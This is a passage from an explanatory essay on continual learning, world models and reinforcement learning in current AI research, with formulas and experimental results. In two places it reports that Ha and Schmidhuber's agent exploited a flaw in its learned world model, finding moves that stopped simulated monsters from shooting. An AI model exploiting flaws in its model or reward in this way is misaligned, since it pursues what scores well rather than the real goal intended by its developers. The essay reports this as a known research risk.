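They started with a model of 1.3 billion parameters and replaced part of one of its 22 layers with a memory of a million slots. For each token, the model looks up a small number of slots (32 for each of four lookup mechanisms) and combines their contents. When a new fact arrives, the method counts how often the model uses each slot while reading it. It then compares these counts with the slots the model used on 1,000 batches of ordinary text, and gives slot i the score

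(share of current lookups that go to i) × log[(1,000 + 1) / (n_i + 1)]

where n_i is the number of ordinary batches that used the slot. If every ordinary batch used it, the logarithm is zero, which protects a slot that does general work such as grammar. If only nine did, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training then updates the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves everything else in the model unchanged.

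The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and then tested it on other general-knowledge questions. After ordinary training of all the weights, its score on those questions dropped by 89%. With LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on to the existing weights, it dropped by 71%. With sparse updates it dropped by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other methods. Each method used the optimiser that worked best for it, but sparse updates also caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same optimiser.

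An 11% loss is still a lot for a thousand facts. If each further thousand lowered the old score by another 11%, it would halve after about six thousand, though the loss may not compound so neatly. Trivia is also far easier to confine to a few slots than a skill such as negotiating, which may draw on the whole network. A practical obstacle is that most existing models have no such memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) added one to a finished model, Qwen-2.5, and again found little forgetting, but the model had only half a billion parameters.

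### Layers that learn as they read

Another family of methods has the model learn as it reads. These methods grew out of efforts to reduce the computation and memory that long contexts require. In a standard transformer, attention compares each token with every earlier one. Reading n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many. The model must also store data about each earlier token in the chips' memory.

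Linear-time sequence models such as Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet replace this growing store with a fixed-size state that they update after every token. Each token then takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, and in principle the context can be unlimited. But the state can hold only a limited amount of information, so the model has to discard old material to make room for new.

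Test-time training tries to make better use of the fixed space by letting some of the network's own weights serve as the state. While the model reads, it keeps predicting the next token and adjusts those weights to reduce its error, much as in pretraining:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇ℓ(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the adjustable weights, ℓ for the loss on the latest stretch of text, and η for the step size. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the step moves the weights in the opposite direction. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) adds an outer round of training beforehand to find starting weights that learn well from such steps.

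The experiment used models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens. As the context grew, test-time training improved in the same way as a transformer with full attention, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet did not. At 128,000 tokens, it also ran 2.7 times as fast as full attention. However, the experiment measured average prediction loss, which is a weak test of whether a model can recall one clause from page 40 of a contract, and compression easily loses such details. Good results at this size also may not carry over to larger models. The Chinese laboratory MiniMax went back to full attention after building a large model with a kind that needs less computation.

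Titans, which Google researchers described at the end of 2024, uses a separate memory network inside the model. In its simplest form, such a memory is a table of numbers M that should return a value v when the model presents a key k. After each token the memory corrects itself:

M_new = M − η(Mk − v)kᵀ

The term Mk − v is the memory's error, so M changes a lot after an unexpected token and hardly at all after a predictable one. If M is a single number that starts at 0, with k = 1, v = 2 and η = 0.5, then three updates on the same pair take M to 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Practical versions also shrink M a little at each step, so old content fades.

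*Nested Learning* (2025) goes further with a model called Hope that chains together memories updating at different speeds. The fast ones follow the current text, and the slow ones hold what should last. Hope also learns part of its own learning rule. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the design to images. It describes five memories that between them produce the keys, values and step size for their own next updates, so how the model learns changes along with what it stores.

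Designs like these come closest to building continual learning into the network, but so far they mostly give it a better memory for one long text. The end-to-end method resets the network to the same starting weights when the next text begins. A company that wanted to keep the changes would have to save a separate set of weights for each customer or merge all customers' changes into one set. Either way, the learning would continue for months, and catastrophic forgetting would again be a danger.

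### Notes, skills and search outside the model

Companies that sell AI agents have mostly avoided the problem by leaving the weights unchanged and letting the model write things down. Hou and colleagues divide what surrounds the model into memory, skills and protocols. Memory holds facts and records of past work, which the system searches when it needs them. Skills are programs or procedures the model can use. The agent Voyager, for example, wrote a piece of code for each new ability and saved it in a library, where a new skill could not overwrite an old one. Protocols are standing instructions, such as a file of rules for a coding project.

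Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models do this. A model has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need, so some notes will be useless and others wrong. Anthropic addresses this with "dreaming", in which the model rereads the logs of earlier sessions while the agent is idle, corrects its notes and arranges them into linked pages. 杨's detailed article on the work, *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (2026), gives an example from Pokémon Red. Claude had recorded a building's position wrongly and kept falling into the same trap. After dreaming, it found the mistake in the original log, rewrote the note and got through.

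The same game shows how much depends on what a model keeps. In 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files about battles, items and characters, spent much of its effort searching them, and won one badge. The later Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of strategies and tested rules and won four badges, and Opus 5.5 finished the game. The newer models are better at everything else too, so we can't credit the notes with the whole difference. A comparison within one model is more informative. Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria on 25 questions about company documents when it used linked pages plus search, against 53% with search alone, according to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's article. That is a modest gain on a small test, and the pages took extra computing power to write and maintain.

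Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built a more careful test. Each of its six tasks is a series of related problems with a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by working through them. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names and earns more the fewer queries it uses. Halfway through, somebody reorganises the database, and part of what the agent has learned becomes false. To separate learning from general ability, the researchers ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every problem:

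gain = (score with experience − score from fresh starts) / (maximum score − score from fresh starts)

If an agent averages 0.40 from fresh starts and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no special memory and only the full history of the task in its context, gained 25.4%. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%.

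Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, and most of their results support this. With GPT-5.4, a memory system called ACE gained 8.6%, while plain context gained 20.1% at less than a third of the cost. But another memory system, Mem0, matched plain context with a gain of 20.2%. The tasks also ran to only tens of problems, so the history mostly fit into the context, which favours a method that keeps everything. The history of an agent that had worked for a year would not fit.

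Some of the failures had little to do with storage. Agents kept early, mistaken beliefs about the database even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. No system learned much on a task about disease studies, apparently because of misleading correlations. Newer models do better on at least one task. 杨 reports that on the database questions, Sonnet 4.6 wrote down only unchecked guesses, while Opus 5 recorded rules it had verified, and the 5.5 models gained substantially from their notes.

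More notes can also make an agent worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a model repeatedly condensed its experience into text. The notes helped at first, then helped less, and eventually the agent did worse than it would have with no memory. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites a similar result from a test in which facts changed. An agent that only added to its notes scored 0.21, and one with no memory scored 0.31. External memory therefore has the opposite problem to forgetting in the weights, because it keeps old material that should be removed.

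### Whether long context and notes are enough

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that AI may not need continual learning. He said pretraining and reinforcement learning give a model very broad skills, and its context provides something like learning on the job, though weaker and shorter-lived. A million tokens can hold what a person would need days or weeks to read. A new engineer might take six months to learn a large codebase, but a model can read it into its context. Amodei thought these two abilities "may just be enough" for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He considered lengthening contexts an engineering problem and thought labs had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

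Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code already records most of what a newcomer has to learn. He gave the example of video editing, where his editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. A model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but he had no way to help it improve as he could a human employee. Amodei answered that a sufficiently capable AI could study past edits, watch the earlier interviews and ask the staff questions.

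That would work for any preference that has left a trace or that somebody can put into words, so a lot depends on how much of a job fits into text. Hassabis has said that a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 24 million tokens, and six months of working days take about 3 billion. An agent that learns by watching would have to discard nearly all of that and keep the right parts. According to *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), a Chinese digest of two interviews from May, Hassabis calls the million-token context a "duct tape" solution. He wrote his doctoral thesis on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that is central to memory, and thinks AI needs something closer to the way the brain replays and consolidates experience during sleep. He put the odds that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs at about even, but he doesn't expect them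 to replace the present approach. In remarks quoted by The AI Corner, he said he could not imagine the field deciding in a couple of years that this approach had been a dead end.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, takes a view closer to Amodei's. In an essay that Hou and colleagues discuss, he treats continual learning as a systems problem. He argues that with more context and compute, a combination of models, memory and search will behave just like a system that learns, and that it needn't learn the way a person does.

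Hou and colleagues take a position in between. They are inclined to think that memory and the software around a model are quickly approaching the most that a general assistant can do, but that AGI is still far off and that longer context, larger memory and more skills won't get there. They argue that people still do much of the work of improving this software, so the system isn't learning by itself, and that the few systems that do improve themselves are immature. They add that what these systems accumulate is tied to its setting, so a rule file for one project is of little use in the next, whereas a skill in the weights carries over more easily.

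The first reason has lost some force since August, because dreaming lets the model revise its own notes. The third reason seems the strongest. Notes work for facts and for procedures that the model can follow once it has read them. But if a skill takes thousands of attempts to acquire, a summary of those attempts may leave out whatever made the last ones succeed. In a similar case mentioned in the survey, an agent shortened its context, lost the reason for a hard-won improvement and then undid the improvement. Still, nobody has measured how much of an ordinary job consists of such skills, and the survey's verdict on AGI is a judgement, not an experimental result.

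The newest models follow Amodei's route. Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026, has a context of a million tokens, according to a cloud provider's catalogue that EconoTimes (2026) reported on. Amodei mentioned the same size in February, so the context has not visibly grown in nine months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so reading a full context afresh costs about $8. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also relies on the software around it, as its results on ARC-AGI-3 showed, and neither model's weights change during use.

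### How far the published methods have come

The claim that the ideas already exist looks plausible for continual learning, because all the main ingredients are in the open literature. There is much less evidence that they work at full size. The largest of these experiments on changing a model's weights used a model with 10 billion parameters, about a seventeenth of the size of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and trained it on large new collections of text rather than on its own work. Test-time training has worked at 3 billion parameters and sparse updating at 1.3 billion. Only notes, search and long context run on the strongest models. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes the weights, so no trial has yet included both approaches.

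*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives the broadest picture of how frontier models perform on work resembling a real job. More than 50 experts wrote its tasks. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and an agent has to pass one level before it can try the next. The best of 17 systems passed 47.7% of all levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks. Feedback and a chance to revise typically added only 5.3 percentage points.

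One failure ends the task, so these scores make agents look less capable than they are. An agent that passed every level it attempted three times out of four, and never got better or worse, would complete about 24% of the tasks and clear about 46% of the levels. The best system's results are close to that, so they give little sign that agents get better or worse with experience. The later levels may also be harder, which would hide some learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing for learning by running the same agent on the same levels with and without its memories. It also recommends checking whether the agent kept the right information, found it again, used it, and did better as a result. A system can fail at any of these steps, and a larger memory helps only with the first.

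## World models and planning

An agent with perfect memory can still do a job badly if it can't predict the results of its actions. A world model is the part of a system that makes these predictions, and many researchers think AGI needs a better one than today's language models have. They disagree about what a world model should predict and whether a large language or video model will learn one without anyone designing it in.

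### How an agent plans with a world model

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write a world model as a probability distribution that a system learns from data:

p(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t)

The model takes in s_t, a summary of the situation at time t, and a_t, the agent's action. It predicts probabilities for the next situation, the next observation o_{t+1} (such as a camera image) and the reward r_t, which measures how good the result is. Some world models don't predict the reward or the observation.

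Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf and has a photograph of the cup already there. A network called an encoder compresses the photograph and the current camera image into lists of numbers. The planner draws several hundred random sequences of movements, and the world model predicts the scene that would follow each one. The planner scores each sequence by how close its predicted scene is to the photograph, draws new sequences similar to the best ones, and repeats this several times. The arm then makes only the first movement of the best sequence. The camera takes a new image and the process starts again, so the next plan begins from the actual scene rather than the predicted one.

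An agent can also practise inside the world model beforehand to learn a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, so that it doesn't have to search when it acts. Either way, one model can serve many tasks. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, points out that a new task needs only a new goal or reward, because the world still responds to actions the same way.

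Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller of this kind in 1990. It had an extra module, the world model, that learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. In 2018 he and David Ha revived the idea with modern neural networks and trained an agent entirely inside simulations generated by its own world model. In one game the agent had to dodge fireballs, and it sometimes found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, which did not work in the real game. Any planner that uses a learned model runs this risk, because it searches for the best predicted outcome and so tends to choose actions whose results the model overestimates.

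### Generating the next frames of video

The most direct design generates the next frames of video, given the action. This is hard because the future is uncertain. If a ball might roll left or right, a network that minimises its average pixel error will draw a faint ball in both places.

Modern video models avoid this by starting from random noise. In a common method called flow matching, training mixes a real frame x₁ with noise x₀:

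x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real frame). The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the frame. To generate a new frame, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted direction in small steps. Depending on the starting noise, the result is a sharp ball on the left or on the right. Many models now do this with compressed codes instead of pixels, but a decoder must turn each code back into a picture, so the code must keep most of the visible detail.

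*DreamFAR* (2026), from Amazon and three universities, describes a model that predicts ten times a second what three cameras on a two-armed robot will record. Its developers trained it and three rival models on the same collection of robot recordings and tested them on 1,000 other recordings. Each model got 15 seconds of real video and then predicted the next 60 seconds from the robot's recorded actions.

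They measured realism with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Over the minute, DreamFAR's FID rose from 15 to 32, while that of Cosmos-Predict 2.5, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, rose from 30 to 73. Another rival's images became blurred within ten seconds. DreamFAR's images stayed realistic for much longer but were only slightly closer to what the cameras had recorded. Its typical pixel error works out at about 15% of the full brightness range, against 16% for Cosmos, although pixel error also rises when a correct image is slightly out of place.

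A developer could use such a model to test a robot's control policy without the robot. DreamFAR tested this with two versions of a policy on three tasks, running each combination 32 times in the real world and 32 times in the model. Average progress in the model and in the real world had a correlation of 0.71, but with only six pairs of averages, unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least this strong about one time in nine. The model generally overestimated progress, and it ranked the two versions correctly on only two of the three tasks.

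Video models can also fail to reproduce objects that have left the camera's view. In one test, a robot put bottles in a bin and its wrist camera moved away. When the camera came back, a version of DreamFAR without long-term memory generated an empty bin. To prevent this, the full model saves a frame whenever the robot touches or releases an object, and retrieves saved frames when the arm returns to a similar position.

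More general video models cover a wider range of scenes but allow less interaction. In Google's Genie 3, agents can stay for only a few minutes and do little beyond walking and jumping, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. World Labs, computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li's company, has said that both Genie 3 and its own earlier video model produce only "what a viewer would see, not what is". World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes its newer model, which generates up to a minute of video and can also produce explicit three-dimensional scenes.

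### Practising in imagination

Dreamer is a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues that practise inside their world models. Its best-known test is to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which requires a series of tools and takes experienced players about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reported that the third version was the first agent to do this without human examples or a specially designed sequence of lessons. Every copy found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second, but a physical robot that needed this much trial and error would break many things while learning.

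The fourth version does not practise in the real game at all. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. A transformer first learned to predict the compressed video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers then added small networks that imitate the players' actions and predict rewards. In the last stage the agent practised inside the model's predictions, where it estimated the return from each imagined moment:

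R_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ)v_t + λR_{t+1}]

Here r_t is the predicted reward, v_t is a network's estimate of the rewards still to come, and λ sets how much to rely on the imagined future instead of that estimate. Training makes an action more likely if R_t is above v_t, meaning the action turned out better than expected, and less likely if R_t is below v_t. A penalty keeps the agent close to human behaviour, which also limits how far it can exploit the model's mistakes.

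The discount factor γ is 0.997, so a reward 1,000 actions ahead counts for only 5% of its value. A thousand actions take 50 seconds, but getting a diamond takes roughly 24,000 actions. The agent gets that far by following a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks that the researchers chose, and the world model helps it with each one.

In 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. The strongest earlier agent to learn only from recordings rarely got beyond making sticks. An agent that Hafner and colleagues built on Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on text and images, made the iron pickaxe in 11% of its games.

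Dreamer 4 also needed few recorded actions. Adding mouse and keyboard data for only 100 hours of the training video improved the model's image accuracy 85% as much as adding it for all of the video. This is encouraging, because almost no video on the internet comes with a record of the actions behind it.

### Predicting in an abstract space

Yann LeCun thinks generating images is the wrong goal, since much of what a camera sees is unpredictable and unimportant, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. His alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each observation into a code, z_t = enc(o_t), and a predictor estimates the next code from the current code and the action. The prediction loss is

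L = ‖pred(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²

Because there is no decoder, the encoder can leave out the leaves, but it can also leave out everything else. If it turns every image into a row of zeros, the predictor can always output zeros and get a perfect loss, though the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. A model that has to reproduce the real image can't get a perfect loss this way.

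*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) avoids collapse by using a second copy of the encoder to produce the targets. The copy's weights are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's weights, and the loss never adjusts them directly, so training can't directly make the targets trivial to predict. This works in practice, but *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has little theoretical support, because such training does not in general minimise any well-defined quantity.

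Maes and colleagues, who include LeCun, penalise collapse openly:

L_total = L + λ·SIGReg(Z)

SIGReg projects Z, a batch of codes, onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from a bell curve. Collapsed codes all fall on a single point, which looks nothing like a bell curve, so the penalty is large. The previous method for training this kind of model entirely from pixels needed a loss with seven terms. The new model's success rate was 18% higher on a task where the agent pushes a block into position, but it did worse on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect this is because scenes that vary in only a few ways don't fit a bell curve in many dimensions. In another test, the model's prediction error jumped when an object suddenly teleported, but a sudden change of colour had no significant effect. LeCun's design should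 react this way, tracking where things are more than how they look.

V-JEPA 2 is the larger test. It learned from over a million hours of internet video by predicting the codes of hidden parts of each clip. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained an action-conditioned predictor on 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. They tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. In 20 attempts with each object, it picked up and placed a cup 80% of the time and a box 65% of the time. Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations, succeeded 15% of the time with the cup and 10% with the box.

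The V-JEPA 2 team also planned with an earlier Cosmos model, which took four minutes to choose each action and never completed the pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action. This is good evidence that planning is faster without generating images. It is weaker evidence that JEPA has a better model of physics, because the team itself adapted Cosmos to robot control and, to save time, gave it a tenth as many candidate actions. The team also moved the camera by hand until it found a position that worked well.

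### Why long plans go wrong

Errors build up when a model predicts from its own predictions, and physics can magnify them, as when a slightly loose grip changes where a bottle lands. If each step adds one unit of error and increases the existing error by 10%, the total is about 16 units after 10 steps and over 1,100 after 50. Frequent replanning helps because each new plan starts from a real observation.

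The number of possible plans grows even faster with each extra step, as in chess. Planners therefore look only a short way ahead, so they can miss the right action when it at first seems to make things worse. If the goal photograph shows a cup on the right and the cup is now on the left, the arm must first move left to fetch it. In the comparison with Cosmos, both models planned just one action ahead, and a planner like that chooses actions that immediately make the scene look more like the photograph.

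Assran and colleagues got around this by using extra photographs as goals, one of the object in the gripper and another of it near its destination. The planner switched from one goal to the next after a set number of steps. As with the list of tasks that guided Dreamer 4, people divided a long problem into short ones, which the world model then solved.

Even with that help, small failures add up over a series of tasks. *DreamFormer* (Kotb, Weber and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot policy in imagination, meaning on a world model's predictions, and tested it on chains of five tasks. The policy completed an average of 2.52 tasks in a row, against 2.34 for a comparable agent. If every task had the same chance of success, an average of 2.52 would imply a 78% chance of completing each task and a 29% chance of completing all five.

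The usual proposal is hierarchical planning, where one level predicts in large steps ("drive to the airport") and another works out the movements. LeCun has long argued for it, but Maes and colleagues still list it as future work, and Oh includes it among the major open challenges.

### Whether language models already have a world model

LeCun also argues that language models cannot fill this gap, because they are confined to text and "can't predict the consequences of their actions" (quoted in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. This comparison has the same weakness as Carmack's, because much of what a child sees is repetitive. It also applies less to the newest models, which also train on images and audio.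 His objection to generating every detail doesn't depend on the amount of data, and it applies to video generators too.

A model may need an internal picture of the world to predict text well. In 2022 researchers trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They could still read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they edited that activity to change a piece, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, which showed that it was using its internal board to predict moves.

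In a less reassuring experiment, transformers learned to predict turn-by-turn driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but the map researchers reconstructed from their predictions contained impossible streets. Most trips follow ordinary routes, so a model can get nearly every turn right with a bad map, and the map's faults show up only when something forces a detour. Together, the two experiments show that a next-token predictor can learn a world model, but that accurate predictions don't prove it has learned one. Both experiments used models trained on one kind of data, so neither settles what a frontier model has learned from a huge mixture.

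The Minecraft results give LeCun some support. Hafner and colleagues found that their video model's internal codes were a better basis for imitating players than Gemma 3's, even without practice in imagination. But the video model had trained on all the Minecraft recordings, while Gemma had trained on only the parts of these recordings relevant to the tasks. Starting from Gemma also worked much better than training from scratch, so Gemma had learned something useful about acting from text and images.

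GPT-6 Astra played the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 efficiently, which it could hardly have done without working out what its actions would do. That result is harder to reconcile with LeCun's claim that language models can't predict consequences. But the claim remains more plausible for the physical world, which is much less predictable than those games.

Developers can also use a language model as an explicit world model. In WebDreamer, an agent that uses a computer proposes several actions, and a language model describes what would follow from each and rates the result. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) tested a version that predicted three futures for each of three actions and rated every future ten times, for a total of 90 ratings per step. Agents with tutorials gained little from the world model, probably because a tutorial supplies much of what the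 predictions would have added. The same language model also chose the actions, predicted the results and rated them, so the extra steps added no new knowledge.

### What AMI Labs is attempting

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. The company wants to build systems that understand the physical world, keep lasting memories, and reason and plan. It lists industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare as applications. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and in early June had about a dozen staff and no product, according to Tech Times. In September Michael Rabbat, who runs its work on world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

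VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes LeCun as saying that when people give JEPA models goals, "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals." That is true of the planner's search, but the result also depends on an accurate world model and a well-chosen goal. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, for example, was pursuing its goal when it exploited a flaw in its world model that kept the monsters from shooting.

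AMI promises open publications and open-source software, but the main published evidence for its approach comes from elsewhere. V-JEPA 2 is Meta's work, although Rabbat and LeCun helped write it, and LeWorldModel comes from university researchers and a Samsung laboratory. Tech Times describes two further preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026. One gave a formal proof about what JEPA learns, which depends heavily on how developers train it, and the other found that current world models are brittle. In November, NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) described a world model by LeCun and three colleagues that adjusts while it plans, for example when an object turns out to be lighter than expected. This adjustment brings a form of continual learning into the planner.

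### How far the designs have scaled

All three designs are published in enough detail for other groups to rebuild them, but the models are still small. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. V-JEPA 2's encoder has about a billion parameters, and the part that predicts the effects of actions has 300 million. Dreamer 4 has 2 billion, and DreamFAR's main network has 1.9 billion. For comparison, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

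DreamFAR trained for six days on 256 chips. A cluster of 100,000 comparable chips, the scale used to train GPT-6 Astra, could in principle do the same work in about 22 minutes. Larger models seem to help. When Assran and colleagues increased V-JEPA 2's encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters, its score at predicting what a cook would do one second later rose from 32.7 to 38.0. World Labs also expects Atlas to keep improving with more compute. But suitable data are scarcer than text, and Transformer reports that companies now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

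Dreamer 4, DreamFAR and V-JEPA 2 all use transformers, so laboratories could scale these models up without abandoning that architecture. Assran and colleagues also connected V-JEPA 2, their video encoder, to a language model, and the combination outperformed other models of its size on several video question-answering tests. A world model could therefore be added to present systems, which would make it an evolution of the current paradigm. Long-range planning looks more like a major roadblock, because people still chose the intermediate goals in the strongest of these results.

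## Learning by trial and error in open-ended tasks

An agent that can't plan a long job may still learn to do it by trying many times and repeating what worked. Reasoning models became much better at mathematics and programming this way. Most other work is harder to learn by trial and error. Often no program can check the result, or the result arrives only after thousands of steps, or the model never happens to try anything that works.

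### How a success changes the model

Developers train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They build practice environments full of tasks with clear correct answers. The model attempts a task, and a program checks the attempt, for example by comparing the final number with an answer key or running the code against tests. The model receives a reward of 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails.

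Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had a model attempt each problem 16 times. A common method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Aᵢ, the advantage, measures how much better attempt i did than the average. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failure about −0.58. Training changes the weights by a policy gradient, where the policy is the model's rule for choosing what to write next:

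Δθ = η · (1/T) Σᵢ Σₜ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢₜ)

Here yᵢₜ is token t of attempt i, and π(yᵢₜ) is the probability the model gave that token, given everything before it. T is the number of tokens in the whole group, and η is the step size. Moving the weights a small step along the gradient ∇ log π(yᵢₜ) makes that token more likely. The update moves them in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Practical versions also limit how far one batch can change the model.

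The method needs a checker to produce rᵢ. It also gives every token in an attempt the same Aᵢ, whether or not that token helped. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

### Sharing one reward among thousands of steps

Credit assignment means working out which steps contributed to the reward. Suppose an agent sets up a company's accounting software in 10,000 steps, each a choice between two options. Only one choice matters, and the agent gets it right half the time. Half its attempts succeed, so each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure has an advantage of −1.

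Every attempt pushes the model the right way at the one choice that matters, because a success makes the right option more likely and a failure makes the wrong one less likely. After 100 attempts, the model has moved 100 steps in the right direction at that choice. The pushes at each of the other 9,999 choices are random and mostly cancel, leaving a net change of about 10 steps per choice. Together, these random changes combine (as the square root of the sum of squares) to about 1,000 steps, ten times the useful change. The two become equal only after about 10,000 attempts.

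The number of attempts needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps. A job ten times as long needs ten times as many attempts, each ten times as long, so it takes about a hundred times the compute. The random changes would be harmless if each choice had its own weights, but all the steps in a neural network share weights, so noise from one choice disturbs the others. Real jobs are usually less extreme because many steps each matter a little.

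A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses a million tokens as a reasonable guess for the length of an attempt at the hardest tasks models can do. At that length, reinforcement learning gives the model roughly a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining, in which the model learns from every token.

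The standard remedy is a value function, V, which estimates how much reward is still to come from each situation. The agent then credits each step with any reward it brought, plus the change in that estimate:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

In the accounting example, V is 0.5 before the choice that matters and either 1 or 0 after it. That step gets a credit of +0.5 or −0.5 and every other step gets zero, so a perfect value function would be enough to identify the crucial choice from a single attempt. The group average in the earlier formula is a limited substitute, because it estimates the value of only the starting point.

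But the agent has to learn the value function V from the same rare results. It may be hard to tell from a half-written program whether the finished one will work, and if V is inaccurate, the agent will credit the wrong steps.

### Whether practice teaches anything new

The policy gradient can strengthen only what the model has tried. If a model's chance of succeeding at a task is one in a million, a group of 16 attempts will almost never include a success. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is why developers start reinforcement learning from a pretrained model. A model that wrote random tokens would practically never earn a reward.

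Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model new ways to solve problems or only makes it use its best existing ones more often. They often test this with Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But given 1,024 attempts at each problem, it would almost always have solved both before training, and now it solves only the first.

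In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and found this pattern on several mathematics tests. But on the BoxNet puzzle, which the original model rarely solved, success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Across 240 questions, the trained model used fewer different approaches per question than the original, but 12.7% of its answers took an approach that the original had not used in 16 tries at the same question. This doesn't prove that the approach was new to the model, because if the original took an approach 2% of the time, 16 tries would miss it 72% of the time.

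Shen and colleagues trained small models on chess, where they could estimate the probability a model gave to every legal move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened good moves that the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it lifted some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also reinforced more wrong ones. The models learned to consider more alternatives but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with sequences of more than five moves.

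On long tasks, making a model's existing abilities more reliable can have much the same effect as giving it new ones. If a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, its chance of completing the proof is about 1 in 10^30. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the chance becomes about 0.6%, and a few hundred attempts will probably be enough. The model would have to improve on easier problems first, since it would never have earned a reward on this one. Such gains in reliability may help explain how models trained by trial and error could prove new theorems in 2026.

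### Work that no program can check

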